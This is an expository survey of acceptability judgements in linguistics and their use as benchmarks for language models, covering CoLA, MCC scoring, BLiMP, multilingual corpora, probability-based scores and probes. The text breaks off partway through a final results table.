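The 13% might also mean that linguists' judgements are unreliable. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, had already argued this. They objected that a typical judgement covers a single sentence or pair and comes from the paper's own author, perhaps after an informal poll of colleagues. Authors tend to explain away judgements that conflict with their theories, and colleagues may know what the theory predicts or sense which answer the author wants. They give the example of the claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?" Linguists proposed several theories to explain this difference, but experiments did not confirm that it exists.

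Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff replied to Gibson and Fedorenko's letter in the same issue. They accepted that judgements can be biased but thought the experiment lacked a control. "What who carried last week" sounded worse to them than "what who carried when", which suggests that the third question word does help when the sentences are otherwise similar. They also warned that requiring an experiment for every judgement would cripple research on languages whose speakers are hard to reach.

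Two large experiments have since measured how often published judgements hold up. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 data points in Adger's textbook on 440 people and found conflicts with the textbook's judgements in at most 2%. The textbook also supplied 948 of CoLA's sentences. Sprouse and colleagues then randomly sampled about 150 pairs of sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, each with one sentence marked in the article as doubtful or unacceptable and a better counterpart. They wrote eight versions of every sentence so that a single odd word could not decide the result. The 936 participants, who had no stake in the theories, either chose the better sentence of each pair or rated the sentences on one of two scales. Their responses agreed with the linguists' judgements for 95% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 5.3 to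 5.6 points.

Sprouse and colleagues point out that agreement between linguists and participants does not prove that the judgements are right, since both groups could be making the same mistake. Disagreement does not show which group is wrong either. In one article, "There is likely to appear a man" was the good sentence and "There is likely a man to appear" the bad one, but the participants preferred the second in all three tasks. The linguist may have misjudged the pair, or the participants may have misread it.

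These figures also cover only English. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, note that the debate had ignored other languages, although these account for about half of the judgements in *Linguistic Inquiry*. A high replication rate in English does not show that the labels are reliable in corpora that copy CoLA's design in other languages, such as *JCoLA* (2023) for Japanese.

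A conflict rate of 2% to 5% is still much lower than CoLA's 13%. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because choosing between two similar sentences is easier than judging one alone. The journal data support this explanation. When Sprouse and colleagues ignored the pairs and looked for the single cut-off that best separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences, 9% to 10% of the sentences still fell on the wrong side, mostly ones that linguists had published as acceptable but participants rated poorly. That figure comes from the most favourable cut-off and from ratings averaged over many people, whereas CoLA's check relied on five. Much of the 13% therefore probably reflects the difficulty of judging a sentence on its own, which a classifier trained on CoLA also has to do.

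## Training and scoring an acceptability classifier

An acceptability classifier labels one sentence at a time as acceptable or unacceptable. Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the dataset's labels, is a poor measure on CoLA because 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable. A program that always predicted "acceptable" would be right about 70% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives such a program a score of 0.

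### Computing the MCC

Suppose that a classifier judges 1,000 sentences, of which 700 are acceptable according to the labels. It accepts 630 of those 700 and rejects 150 of the other 300. A confusion matrix sorts its answers into four groups:

| | Answer: acceptable | Answer: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Label: acceptable | 630 true positives (TP) | 70 false negatives (FN) |
| Label: unacceptable | 150 false positives (FP) | 150 true negatives (TN) |

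The MCC combines the four counts:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{630 \times 150 - 150 \times 70}{\sqrt{780 \times 700 \times 300 \times 220}} \approx 0.44$$

The classifier's accuracy is 78%, only eight points above the program that accepts everything. For that program, TP is 700, FP is 300 and the other counts are 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which researchers score as 0 by convention. A program that accepts 70% of sentences at random would on average accept 490 of the acceptable ones and 210 of the unacceptable ones. With those counts, the numerator is 490 × 90 − 210 × 210, which is also 0. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the answers when each is written as a column of 0s and 1s.

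### Learning from real and fake sentences

CoLA's 8,551 training sentences are too few to teach English to a network that starts with none. Warstadt and colleagues therefore did most of the training on a task with unlimited examples, telling real sentences from fake ones:

1. They trained an LSTM language model on the British National Corpus.
2. They made fake sentences in two ways. Some were samples from the language model, such as "either excessive tenure does not threaten a value to death". Others were real sentences with some of the words shuffled and the rest left in place, such as "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?"
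3. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, to distinguish the sentences of the corpus from an equal number of fakes.
4. They froze the encoder, so that its weights no longer changed, and trained a small classifier on CoLA to predict the label from the encoder's vector.

The encoder is an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each word. It combines these into one sentence vector by taking the largest value at each position across the word vectors. In the best version, the input for each word comes from the language model's hidden states, so it already reflects the words before it. Making the fake sentences took no knowledge of grammar, and Warstadt and colleagues expected that many of the features that distinguish fake sentences from real ones would also help with CoLA.

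The table gives the best run of each experiment. The human scores come from the five linguistics students who judged 200 of the sentences.

| Model or judge | MCC, in-domain | MCC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, trained on CoLA | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Language model with a cut-off on its probabilities | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Real/fake encoder, no training on CoLA | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Encoder and classifier trained only on CoLA | 0.278 | 0.155 |
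| Real/fake encoder, then a classifier trained on CoLA | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Average student | 0.644 | 0.738 |
| Majority of the five students | 0.695 | 0.815 |

The first model adds up the vectors of the words, so it gives "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" the same score. Its MCC is close to 0, so word choice alone does little to predict CoLA's labels. Every LSTM did better, so the LSTMs made some use of word order. The best classifier still scored far below the students. Its accuracy of 77.2% in-domain and 73.2% out-of-domain was only a few points better than always answering "acceptable".

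The classifiers trained on CoLA did worse on sentences from the six publications they had not seen, although the students found those sentences slightly easier. To check whether this was specific to those six, Warstadt and colleagues tried five other random choices of held-out publications, with 20 runs each. The average MCC was lower on the held-out publications in four of the five, by up to 0.162, and slightly higher in the other. They concluded that the classifiers had partly specialised in the constructions that their training sources discuss.

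### How much the labels teach

Warstadt and colleagues also varied the number of labelled sentences, training on random samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 and on the full set. Each tenfold increase in the number of sentences raised the score by about the same amount. Classifiers trained on 300 sentences, fewer than 100 of them unacceptable, had already made much of the gain. Warstadt and colleagues took this as support for their view that training on the labels mostly teaches the classifier to use what the encoder has already learned.

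The inference is reasonable for a sample of 300 sentences, which can illustrate only a fraction of the constructions in CoLA. With more labels, though, the classifier probably also learned some grammar from them. If the labels only defined the question, the curve should have leveled off after a few hundred sentences. It kept rising, and Warstadt and colleagues suggest that ten times as many labels might help significantly.

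### Five targeted tests

A single MCC for the whole corpus doesn't show which rules a classifier has learned, so Warstadt and colleagues used templates to generate five sets of simple sentences, each testing one contrast that nearly any speaker would get right. The word-order set has 100 combinations of subject, verb and object in five orders, of which only subject-verb-object is acceptable. The set on wh-extraction, the movement of a question word away from its usual place, tests whether a network detects that "what" must stand for something missing later in the sentence. The causative set has 91 verb-object pairs. In 36 of them, the object can also be the verb's subject. For example, "the bubble popped" is acceptable, but "the bubble blew" is not. The last two sets test agreement between subject and verb, and between a subject and a reflexive pronoun such as "myself".

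The table gives the MCC on each set for the language model with a cut-off, whichever of four trained classifiers did best on that set, and the classifier that did best on CoLA overall.

| Test | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Language model | Best trained classifier | Classifier with best CoLA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Bo read the book. | Bo the book read. | 0.801 | 0.988 | 0.650 |
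| Wh-extraction | What did John fry? | What did John fry the potato? | 0.601 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| Causatives | The bubble popped. | The bubble blew. | 0.270 | 0.633 | 0.449 |
| Agreement | My friend has to go. | My friend have to go. | 0.599 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Reflexives | I amused myself. | I amused herself. | 0.152 | 0.150 | −0.020 |

The classifier that scored 0.988 on word order used word vectors pretrained on far more text than a child hears. The score is also weak evidence that the network learned grammar. Every acceptable sentence in the set has the form name, verb, "the", noun, so a network can score well by learning which kind of word belongs in each position.

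On wh-extraction, the language model did far better than any trained classifier. The classifier with the best CoLA score had no success, though its word vectors came from the same language model. So the language model's information about the missing object did not reach the classifier's answer. The same happened with agreement, which surprised Warstadt and colleagues because LSTMs had done well on the agreement problems of Linzen and colleagues. They suspect that CoLA has too few relevant examples, since only about 6% of its sentences contain errors in the form of a word. The real/fake task may also be part of the cause. A sampled or shuffled sentence usually has something more obvious wrong with it than one verb ending, so an encoder can spot fakes without keeping track of endings.

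The pattern reverses on the causative set, where all four trained classifiers beat the language model. The one that reached 0.633 was trained only on CoLA, using the language model's word vectors. More than 40% of CoLA's development sentences involve verbs with unusual patterns of subjects and objects, so the classifiers could learn most from the labels here. This result is the clearest sign that they learned specific facts from the labels.

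### BERT, GPT and the annotated development set

Templates cover only a few constructions. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, instead annotated all 1,043 sentences of CoLA's development set, which researchers use for tuning and error analysis. One of the two, a trained linguist, labelled each sentence with the constructions it contains, using 13 broad classes, such as questions and embedded clauses, and 59 narrower ones. The average sentence belongs to about three of the broad classes.

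Warstadt and Bowman used these annotations to compare the 2018 encoder with two transformers, GPT and BERT. GPT had learned to predict the next word of a text, while BERT had learned to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides and to tell whether one sentence follows another. They fine-tuned both transformers, so training on CoLA adjusted all their weights. Over 20 runs on the test set, the mean MCC was 0.320 for the 2018 encoder, 0.528 for GPT and 0.582 for BERT, compared with 0.697 for the average linguistics student. They left out five of BERT's runs, which had collapsed to an MCC of 0.

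All three models did best on simple sentences such as "Bo ate an apple". They did nearly as well as their own average on some complex structures, including verbs with several objects, as in "Sue gave Dan a book", and passives. They did better on embedded statements and infinitives than on embedded questions and relative clauses. Questions were hard for every model. In "What do you think I ate?", a network has to connect "what" to "ate", the verb it is the object of, across four words. BERT's and GPT's scores also fell steadily as sentences got longer.

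The transformers' lead was especially large where related words are far apart, as in "Bo tries to love himself", or where a phrase has moved away from its verb, as in "Bo practiced on the train an important presentation". They had little or no advantage on sentences with optional modifiers. Warstadt and Bowman suggest that attention helps because it connects any two words directly, whatever the distance. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate attention, because the transformers were also trained on more text and were the only models whose encoders changed during training on CoLA.

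Warstadt and Bowman caution that a sentence containing a question may be unacceptable for an unrelated reason. Some classes also overlap because of a single source. For example, embedded questions often occur with ellipsis, largely because one article in CoLA is about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who". A low score on a class could come from the encoder, CoLA's training sentences or the small classifier. Warstadt and Bowman didn't discuss any narrow class with fewer than 50 sentences.

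### Passing the human score

CoLA became one of the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark for English language understanding with a public leaderboard. To compare people with the systems on the leaderboard, Nangia and Bowman (2019, *Human vs. Muppet*) had crowdworkers label 500 of CoLA's test sentences after a short training exercise with 20 examples. The majority vote of five workers had an MCC of 0.664. The best system on 24 May 2019, a BERT variant called BigBird, scored 0.654.

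ALBERT and StructBERT, two other transformers related to BERT, were among the first systems to outscore the crowdworkers. *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues, 2021) lists them at 69.1 and 69.2. It calls these figures accuracies, but they must be MCCs of 0.691 and 0.692, because GLUE ranks CoLA results by MCC multiplied by 100 and an accuracy of 69% would be no better than always answering "acceptable". It also lists a 2021 system at 86.4, which makes sense as an accuracy and so cannot be ranked against the others.

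| System or judges | MCC | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 encoder, mean of 20 runs | 0.320 | Full test set |
| GPT, mean of 20 runs | 0.528 | Full test set |
| BERT, mean of the 15 runs that did not collapse | 0.582 | Full test set |
| BigBird | 0.654 | Full test set |
| Crowdworkers, majority of five | 0.664 | 500 test sentences |
| ALBERT | 0.691 | Full test set |
| StructBERT | 0.692 | Full test set |
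| Linguistics students, majority of five | 0.713 | 200 development sentences |

GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), has no acceptability task, and CoLA scores have since been a less prominent measure of new models. In a recent paper, *QFrCoLA*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) fine-tuned a smaller version of BERT over ten runs. Its average MCC was 0.639 on CoLA's in-domain development sentences and 0.544 on the out-of-domain ones, so it still did worse on sentences from unfamiliar publications. Beauchemin and Khoury also tested open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama and Mistral, without training them on CoLA. Nearly all of these scored close to 0. But they were tested with a general-purpose classification tool designed for models that have already learned natural language inference, so the tool may have caused the low scores.

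These results don't show how well the strongest current models perform. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked such models whether sentences in 30 languages contained errors. On sentences that linguists had written and checked but that had not been selected for difficulty, the models' MCCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because the sentences don't come from CoLA, but they suggest that such models now have little trouble detecting ordinary errors.

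Researchers still use CoLA to study what happens inside a model. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on CoLA and on similar corpora in other languages. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, which requires no cut-off. Unlike the 2018 experiments, it also scores the probe on sentences that differ in plausibility, where a probe that responds mainly to syntax should do badly.

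### Why a score above the human one means little

The linguistics students' majority vote contradicted 13% of CoLA's labels, so a classifier that always agreed with the majority would have an MCC of about 0.71. To score higher, a classifier has to match some of the labels that the majority rejected, and those matches raise its MCC even where the label is wrong. The students never studied the training set, but a classifier can also learn an author's preferences from that author's other sentences there.

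In Nangia and Bowman's data, the gap between crowdworkers and BERT more than doubled on the sentences where all five workers gave the same answer. The workers' MCC rose from 0.664 on the full test set to 0.836 on these sentences, while BERT's rose only from 0.605 to 0.692. This selection favours people to some extent, since it keeps the sentences that people find clear. Still, the scores on the full test set understate how far BERT lagged on sentences that hardly anyone would dispute.

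The human scores are also imprecise. Random sampling of the 500 sentences gives the crowdworkers' MCC a standard error of roughly three points on GLUE's scale, about as large as ALBERT's lead over them. The crowdworkers had seen only 20 examples, and the students, who knew more linguistics, scored about five points higher. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes a similar criticism of SuperGLUE, where one of the human scores is based on 100 test examples.

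Cleaner labels would help, but checking them takes many native speakers, who are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find. Large language models could check them cheaply, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against this because the checking models resemble the models under test. If both prefer the same sentences, the checking removes the items the tested models would have failed.

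### Corpora in other languages

Trotta and colleagues built ItaCoLA, a set of 9,722 Italian sentences, following CoLA's procedure. A fine-tuned Italian BERT had a mean MCC of 0.603 on it, against 0.278 for an LSTM. These results were close to the English ones. On out-of-domain sentences, BERT's score dropped to 0.198. Much of that drop may come from the test itself. Its sentences came from psycholinguistic experiments in which people rated them from 1 to 7, and Trotta and colleagues turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels by cutting the scale at 3.5.

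They also trained a multilingual transformer on English or Italian and tested it on the other language. Training on English labels alone gave an MCC of 0.114 on Italian, and training on Italian labels alone gave the same score on English. Training on both sets of labels raised its score on Italian from 0.440 to 0.517 and on English from 0.453 to 0.508. The poor transfer again suggests that classifiers learn a good deal of language-specific detail from labels. If labels only taught a model to use grammar it already knew, English labels should have been nearly enough for Italian.

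For Japanese, *JCoLA* has an in-domain part, with 8,649 sentences from textbooks and handbooks, and an out-of-domain part, with 1,371 sentences from journal articles, which tend to illustrate subtler points. On the in-domain test set, the best model had an MCC of 0.461 and the majority of human judges 0.437. On the out-of-domain test set, the best model had 0.507, an individual judge 0.653 and the majority 1.000. The human majority agreed with only 79.5% of the in-domain labels, so the model's higher score there reflects closer agreement with disputed labels. Taiga Someya and colleagues, who compiled the corpus, had deleted the 380 journal sentences on which the majority disagreed with the label. This made the majority's out-of-domain score perfect and also raised the individual judges' score.

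The errors on the journal sentences follow a pattern like the one in English. The nine models averaged 0.599 on simple sentences and 0.248 on the other constructions. They did relatively well on local rules, such as which case marker a noun takes next to its verb. For example, "John-ga hon-o yonda" ("John read a book") is acceptable, but replacing "hon-o" with "hon-ni" makes it unacceptable. The models did worse when the related words were at opposite ends of the sentence. For example, a Japanese verb can take an honorific form if its subject has high status, so the form is right in "Prof. Ito praised Mary" and wrong in "Mary praised Prof. Ito". Similarly, "daremo" ("nobody") at the start of a sentence needs a negated verb at the end. The evidence for agreement is fairly good, since the out-of-domain data has 105 sentences testing it, but only 12 test words like "daremo".

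Beauchemin and Khoury's French corpus, QFrCoLA, is larger than CoLA, with 25,153 in-domain sentences, but it tests prescriptive rules, which CoLA leaves out. Its examples come from Quebec's official language office, which publishes them to show people how they ought to write.

MELA, which Burkert and colleagues call the largest multilingual acceptability benchmark, has about 46,000 judgements in ten languages. Results can still be imprecise when researchers test on only a small part of it. *MTQ-Eval* (2025), for example, reports MCCs for 20 randomly chosen sentences per language. With so few sentences, a program that guesses at random would often score above 0.2 or below −0.2.

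### The harder sentences of M-GATE

Burkert and colleagues designed M-GATE's main grammar test to be difficult for current models. Three professional linguists for each language wrote sentences, with and without errors, and tested each one on five language models. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it without knowing which models had misjudged it, and one objection was enough to discard it. From the remaining sentences, Burkert and colleagues chose the hardest 50 with an error and the hardest 50 without for each language.

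On this test, the best of 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average MCC of 0.36, and the median model had −0.02. Burkert and colleagues stress that the test is deliberately difficult and that the same models did well on ordinary errors. A score below 0 mostly shows that a model makes the same mistakes as the five models that helped choose the sentences. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. Half of the sentences contained an error, but the models flagged only 45%, and they were better at accepting correct sentences than at detecting incorrect ones.

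One likely reason is that native speakers often make many of these errors, so they are common in the models' training text. For example, the Finnish sentence for "We were supposed to go to Thailand" has "Thaimaaseen" where the standard form is "Thaimaahan". The English items include rules of careful writing, such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go". A model that accepts "it is important that he goes" fails M-GATE's test, but many English speakers would accept it too. Unlike CoLA, M-GATE takes its standard from language academies and similar authorities, so a low score is much stronger evidence that a model doesn't enforce the written norm than that it lacks the grammar native speakers know.

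## Reading judgements from a language model without training a classifier

A classifier trained on CoLA may have learned some of its grammar from the labels, which children never receive. A language model needs only ordinary text, and researchers can try to read a judgement from the probabilities it gives to sentences. The comparison with children is still unfair, because current models see far more language than children do. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 100,000 times what a child hears by the age of nine.

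### Adjusting the probability of a sentence

The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence picked at random is exactly that one. Lau and colleagues point out that this chance is tiny even for a good sentence. In one of their examples, speakers gave a sentence about deadly firepower an average rating of 3.69 out of 4, but it occurs only once among the nearly five million sentences in the British National Corpus.

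A cut-off on raw probability cannot separate good sentences from bad ones. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. A lower cut-off would still admit only a finite number, and English has infinitely many good sentences. Length and word choice also distort a ranking by probability. Every added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and "I saw a yak" is less probable than "I saw a cat", though people find them about equally acceptable.

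Lau and colleagues therefore converted probabilities into scores that discount length and word frequency. The simplest score divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of words. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which other researchers had devised for a different task, also subtracts the unigram log-probability, the value the sentence would have if every word occurred independently at its ordinary frequency. Word LogProb Min-1 depends on a single word, the one that is least expected in its place relative to its ordinary frequency:

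$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

$$\text{Word LogProb Min-1}(S) = \min_{w \in S}\left(-\frac{\log P_m(w)}{\log P_u(w)}\right)$$

Here P_m is the model's probability, P_u the unigram probability and |S| the number of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the words of "I saw a yak" base-10 log probabilities of −1, −3, −1 and −5, totalling −10. Their unigram log probabilities are −2, −4, −2 and −7, totalling −15. SLOR is then (−10 + 15)/4 = 1.25. The least expected word relative to its frequency is "saw", with a ratio of 3/4, so Word LogProb Min-1 is −0.75. The table gives the scores of four sentences, calculated the same way.

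| Sentence | Log-probability | Log-probability per word | SLOR | Word LogProb Min-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −8 | −2.0 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| I saw a yak | −10 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| I saw a cat and a yak | −14 | −2.0 | 1.43 | −0.75 |
| I saw cat | −9 | −3.0 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

Raw probability ranks "I saw cat" above two acceptable sentences. Dividing the log probability by sentence length ranks it last, but still penalises "yak" for being a rare word. SLOR removes that penalty. Word LogProb Min-1 suits sentences with a single error, because averaging over many words would dilute the error's effect on the score.

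SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the data determine the size of the correction instead. Their score is

$$\frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

where *p* is the sentence's log-probability, *u* its unigram log-probability and ℓ its length. SLOR is the case where β is 1 and γ is 0. They fitted β and γ to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. β came out below 1 and γ above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both word frequency and length. For two of the larger models, the new score's correlation with the ratings was 0.17 higher than SLOR's. That closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the correlation of 0.86 between two random halves of the human raters. Larger models needed less correction for rare words, because they are better at predicting a rare word where the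 context makes it likely. Fitting the score brings human ratings back in, but two fitted numbers cannot teach a model much grammar.

Correlations with human ratings have risen as models have improved. Lappin (2026) reviews the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. In the study by Lau and colleagues, the best model, a recurrent network trained on about 100 million words, reached 0.53. In 2020, the transformers BERT and XLNet reached 0.70 to 0.74 with PenLP, which divides the log-probability by ((5 + |S|)/6)^0.8, where |S| is the sentence length. Between 5 and 25 words, this divisor grows by a factor of about 2.4, while length grows by a factor of 5, which fits the finding that dividing by length overcorrects. Recent open models reach 0.72 to 0.79, but these are rank correlations on other sentences, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier results.

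### Comparing two sentences that differ in one respect

Length and word frequency affect the result much less when the two sentences compared are nearly identical. The standard English test of this kind is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), which Warstadt, Alicia Parrish and others published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one contrast in areas such as agreement, reflexive pronouns, passives and questions. A program generated pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" from templates. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

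Unlike CoLA, BLiMP needs no trained classifier or cut-off, and it gives a separate score for each contrast, based on 1,000 pairs. But it covers only contrasts that someone wrote a template for, while CoLA contains examples that linguists published. The templates also produce some odd sentences. The most important limitation is that the model only has to rank two sentences, which is easier than judging one. Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a better one, and that a model with human-like knowledge should be able to do this too.

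Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why pairs can work where a cut-off fails. In their account, a speaker has a message to convey, with probability P(m), and makes an error in expressing it with a small probability ε. At each step there are K possible errors, all equally likely. The grammatical sentence for the message then has probability P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has probability P(m)ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

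$$\frac{P(\text{grammatical})}{P(\text{ungrammatical})} = \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The probability of the message cancels out when we compare two sentences with the same message. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner, however unusual the message is. If the messages differ, their probabilities don't cancel, so an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely talk about more than one moon.

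Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The first was that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be related, because the sentences share a message. This held in both languages, though the relationship was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart. The second was that the gap in log-probability would grow with the gap in people's ratings, and it did. In English, this relationship was also weaker when the meanings differed more, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

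The third prediction was that probability would separate good and bad sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and tried five scores, including SLOR, with GPT-2 and Llama 3. The AUC (0.5 is chance) never exceeded 0.75, though the same models chose the right sentence in about 80% of pairs. On this account, even a model that had learned the probabilities of English perfectly could have a low AUC, so a low AUC is weak evidence that a model has not learned grammar. This only partly answers Leivada's objection, because success on pairs does not show that a model could judge a sentence on its own.

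### Pairs built from rare words

BLiMP mostly uses common words, so a model might do well because it has seen similar phrases. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 sets with words from three frequency ranges. The common words occur between about 3 and 300 times per million words, and the rarest occur between once per 6 million words and once per 63 million. One pair of rare-word sentences is "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and "All fitters are toiled by most laymen".

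Rare words made the sentences much less probable but had little effect on overall accuracy. For seven models, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points from the most common to the rarest words, so dependence on familiar phrases explains little of the overall score. Accuracy fell much more on a few contrasts. On one set of passives, it fell by 14.1 points, from 79.9%. To reject "toiled" in a passive, a model must have learned that "toil" does not take an object, and it has few chances to learn this about a rare verb. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points on another set, which requires the gender of a noun, for example that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) edifies "herself".

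Agreement was more robust, because word endings carry the information. On one set where a relative clause puts another noun before the verb, accuracy rose by 9.1 points with the rarest words. White and Arase suggest that common words give misleading cues, such as a nearby noun that often appears with the verb.

Some of the drops reflect words that people do not know either. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the sets, including eight on which the models' scores had dropped. In those eight, excluding pairs they could not decide, the speakers chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' decline on these sets shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. The remaining decline is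 better evidence that the models lack knowledge of particular words than that they lack grammatical rules.

### Letting language models check the pairs

Templates sometimes produce pairs on which native speakers reject the intended answer. BLiMP had about 20 crowdworkers judge each of 348 pairs, and on 19 pairs at most half the workers chose the intended sentence. In one such pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" is meant to be acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable.

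*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* used three commercial models to do this checking for the 348 BLiMP pairs and for 1,693 pairs in Quebec French that native speakers had also judged. When the models had to choose the more natural sentence of each BLiMP pair, they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer people had rejected, while a single human judge found 47%.

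The models also flagged good pairs, and these tended to be harder for language models than the other good pairs. The main filter prompted one of the models to rate each sentence separately, and flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. Among pairs that people had supported, ten open language models were 18.9 points less accurate on flagged pairs than on the rest. Deleting every flagged pair raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In a repeat on Dutch pairs, with the procedure fixed in advance, the accuracy gap was 13.4 points and the extra gain from deleting flagged pairs was 1.6 points.

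Pairs that one human judge got "wrong" were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points, so part of the effect comes from judges disagreeing more about difficult pairs. The main filter's gap was 5.8 points larger. Filtering by a model and filtering by people gave the same average accuracy for English and Dutch, but the model-filtered French test was 3.4 points easier. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed. A machine-checked benchmark can therefore still show which of two models is better, but it may overstate how close they are to native speakers. Sending the flagged pairs to human judges, instead of deleting them, avoids the problem.

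### Asking the model in words

Linguists usually ask people whether a sentence is acceptable, and researchers can ask a chatbot the same question. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada did this with three language models in 2023. According to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), the models' accuracy was near chance and they were biased towards answering "yes".

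Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in the same year that such questions underestimate what a model has learned, because answering them takes more than grammar. A model could know sentence structure just as well and still fail because it had never come across the word "grammatical". In 2024 they and others retested Dentella's sentences and found that the models' probabilities agreed with human judgements much better than their answers had. With prompts closer to the human task, the models also matched the linguists' intended labels more often than people did. Siyuan Song and colleagues compared the two methods on the same English pairs in 2025 and concluded that language models fail to introspect about their grammatical knowledge, meaning that a model's answer about a sentence doesn't reliably reflect its own probabilities.

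Which method gives the higher score now depends on the model and the language. Chen and Jumelet tested six families of models on 121,305 agreement pairs in 101 languages. They compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences in a pair, and also asked the model which sentence was correct. The table shows accuracy for the largest model in each of three families, before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

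| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking which is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 80.9 | 54.5 |

Averaged over all six families, probabilities were right 81.9% of the time and answers 70.1%. Post-training lowered the accuracy of the probabilities to 78.3%. Accuracy varied more by language than by method. Probabilities were right 97.9% of the time in the seven languages with the most web text, but 65.3% in the 36 languages with the least.

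In English, large models now judge acceptability better when asked directly than when their sentence probabilities are compared. White and Arase asked models whether each sentence in a pair was grammatically acceptable and compared the probability of "yes" for the two sentences. The largest Qwen 2.5 model without post-training scored 85.9% when asked and 76.6% by sentence probability. A post-trained Gemma 4 model scored 88.3% and 58.9% respectively, but one small Gemma model scored 52.9% when asked and 77.3% by probability. Comparing the two answers also removes the effect of the bias towards "yes" that Dentella and colleagues found, because a model that favours "yes" for both sentences can still get the pair right if it gives "yes" a higher probability for the acceptable one. These scores therefore do not show that the model would judge a single sentence correctly.

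When a language model is asked whether a sentence is acceptable, a correct answer has a weakness similar to that of a CoLA classifier as evidence about learning from text alone. Large models may train on linguistics papers, language lessons and possibly the BLiMP paper itself, and post-training then teaches them to answer questions. A model could have learned which examples linguists reject from discussions of those examples.

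### Looking for the judgement in the network's vectors

A model's hidden states may distinguish good sentences from bad ones even when its probabilities and answers do not. Probes test for this. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trains a probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with damaged versions of them. A program damaged the sentences by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for the sentence's last token. The training task resembles the real/fake task of Warstadt and colleagues, but the language model's weights stay fixed.

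The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The probability score is the log-probability per token. SyntaxGym is another set of English test sentences.

| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP pairs, share correct | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
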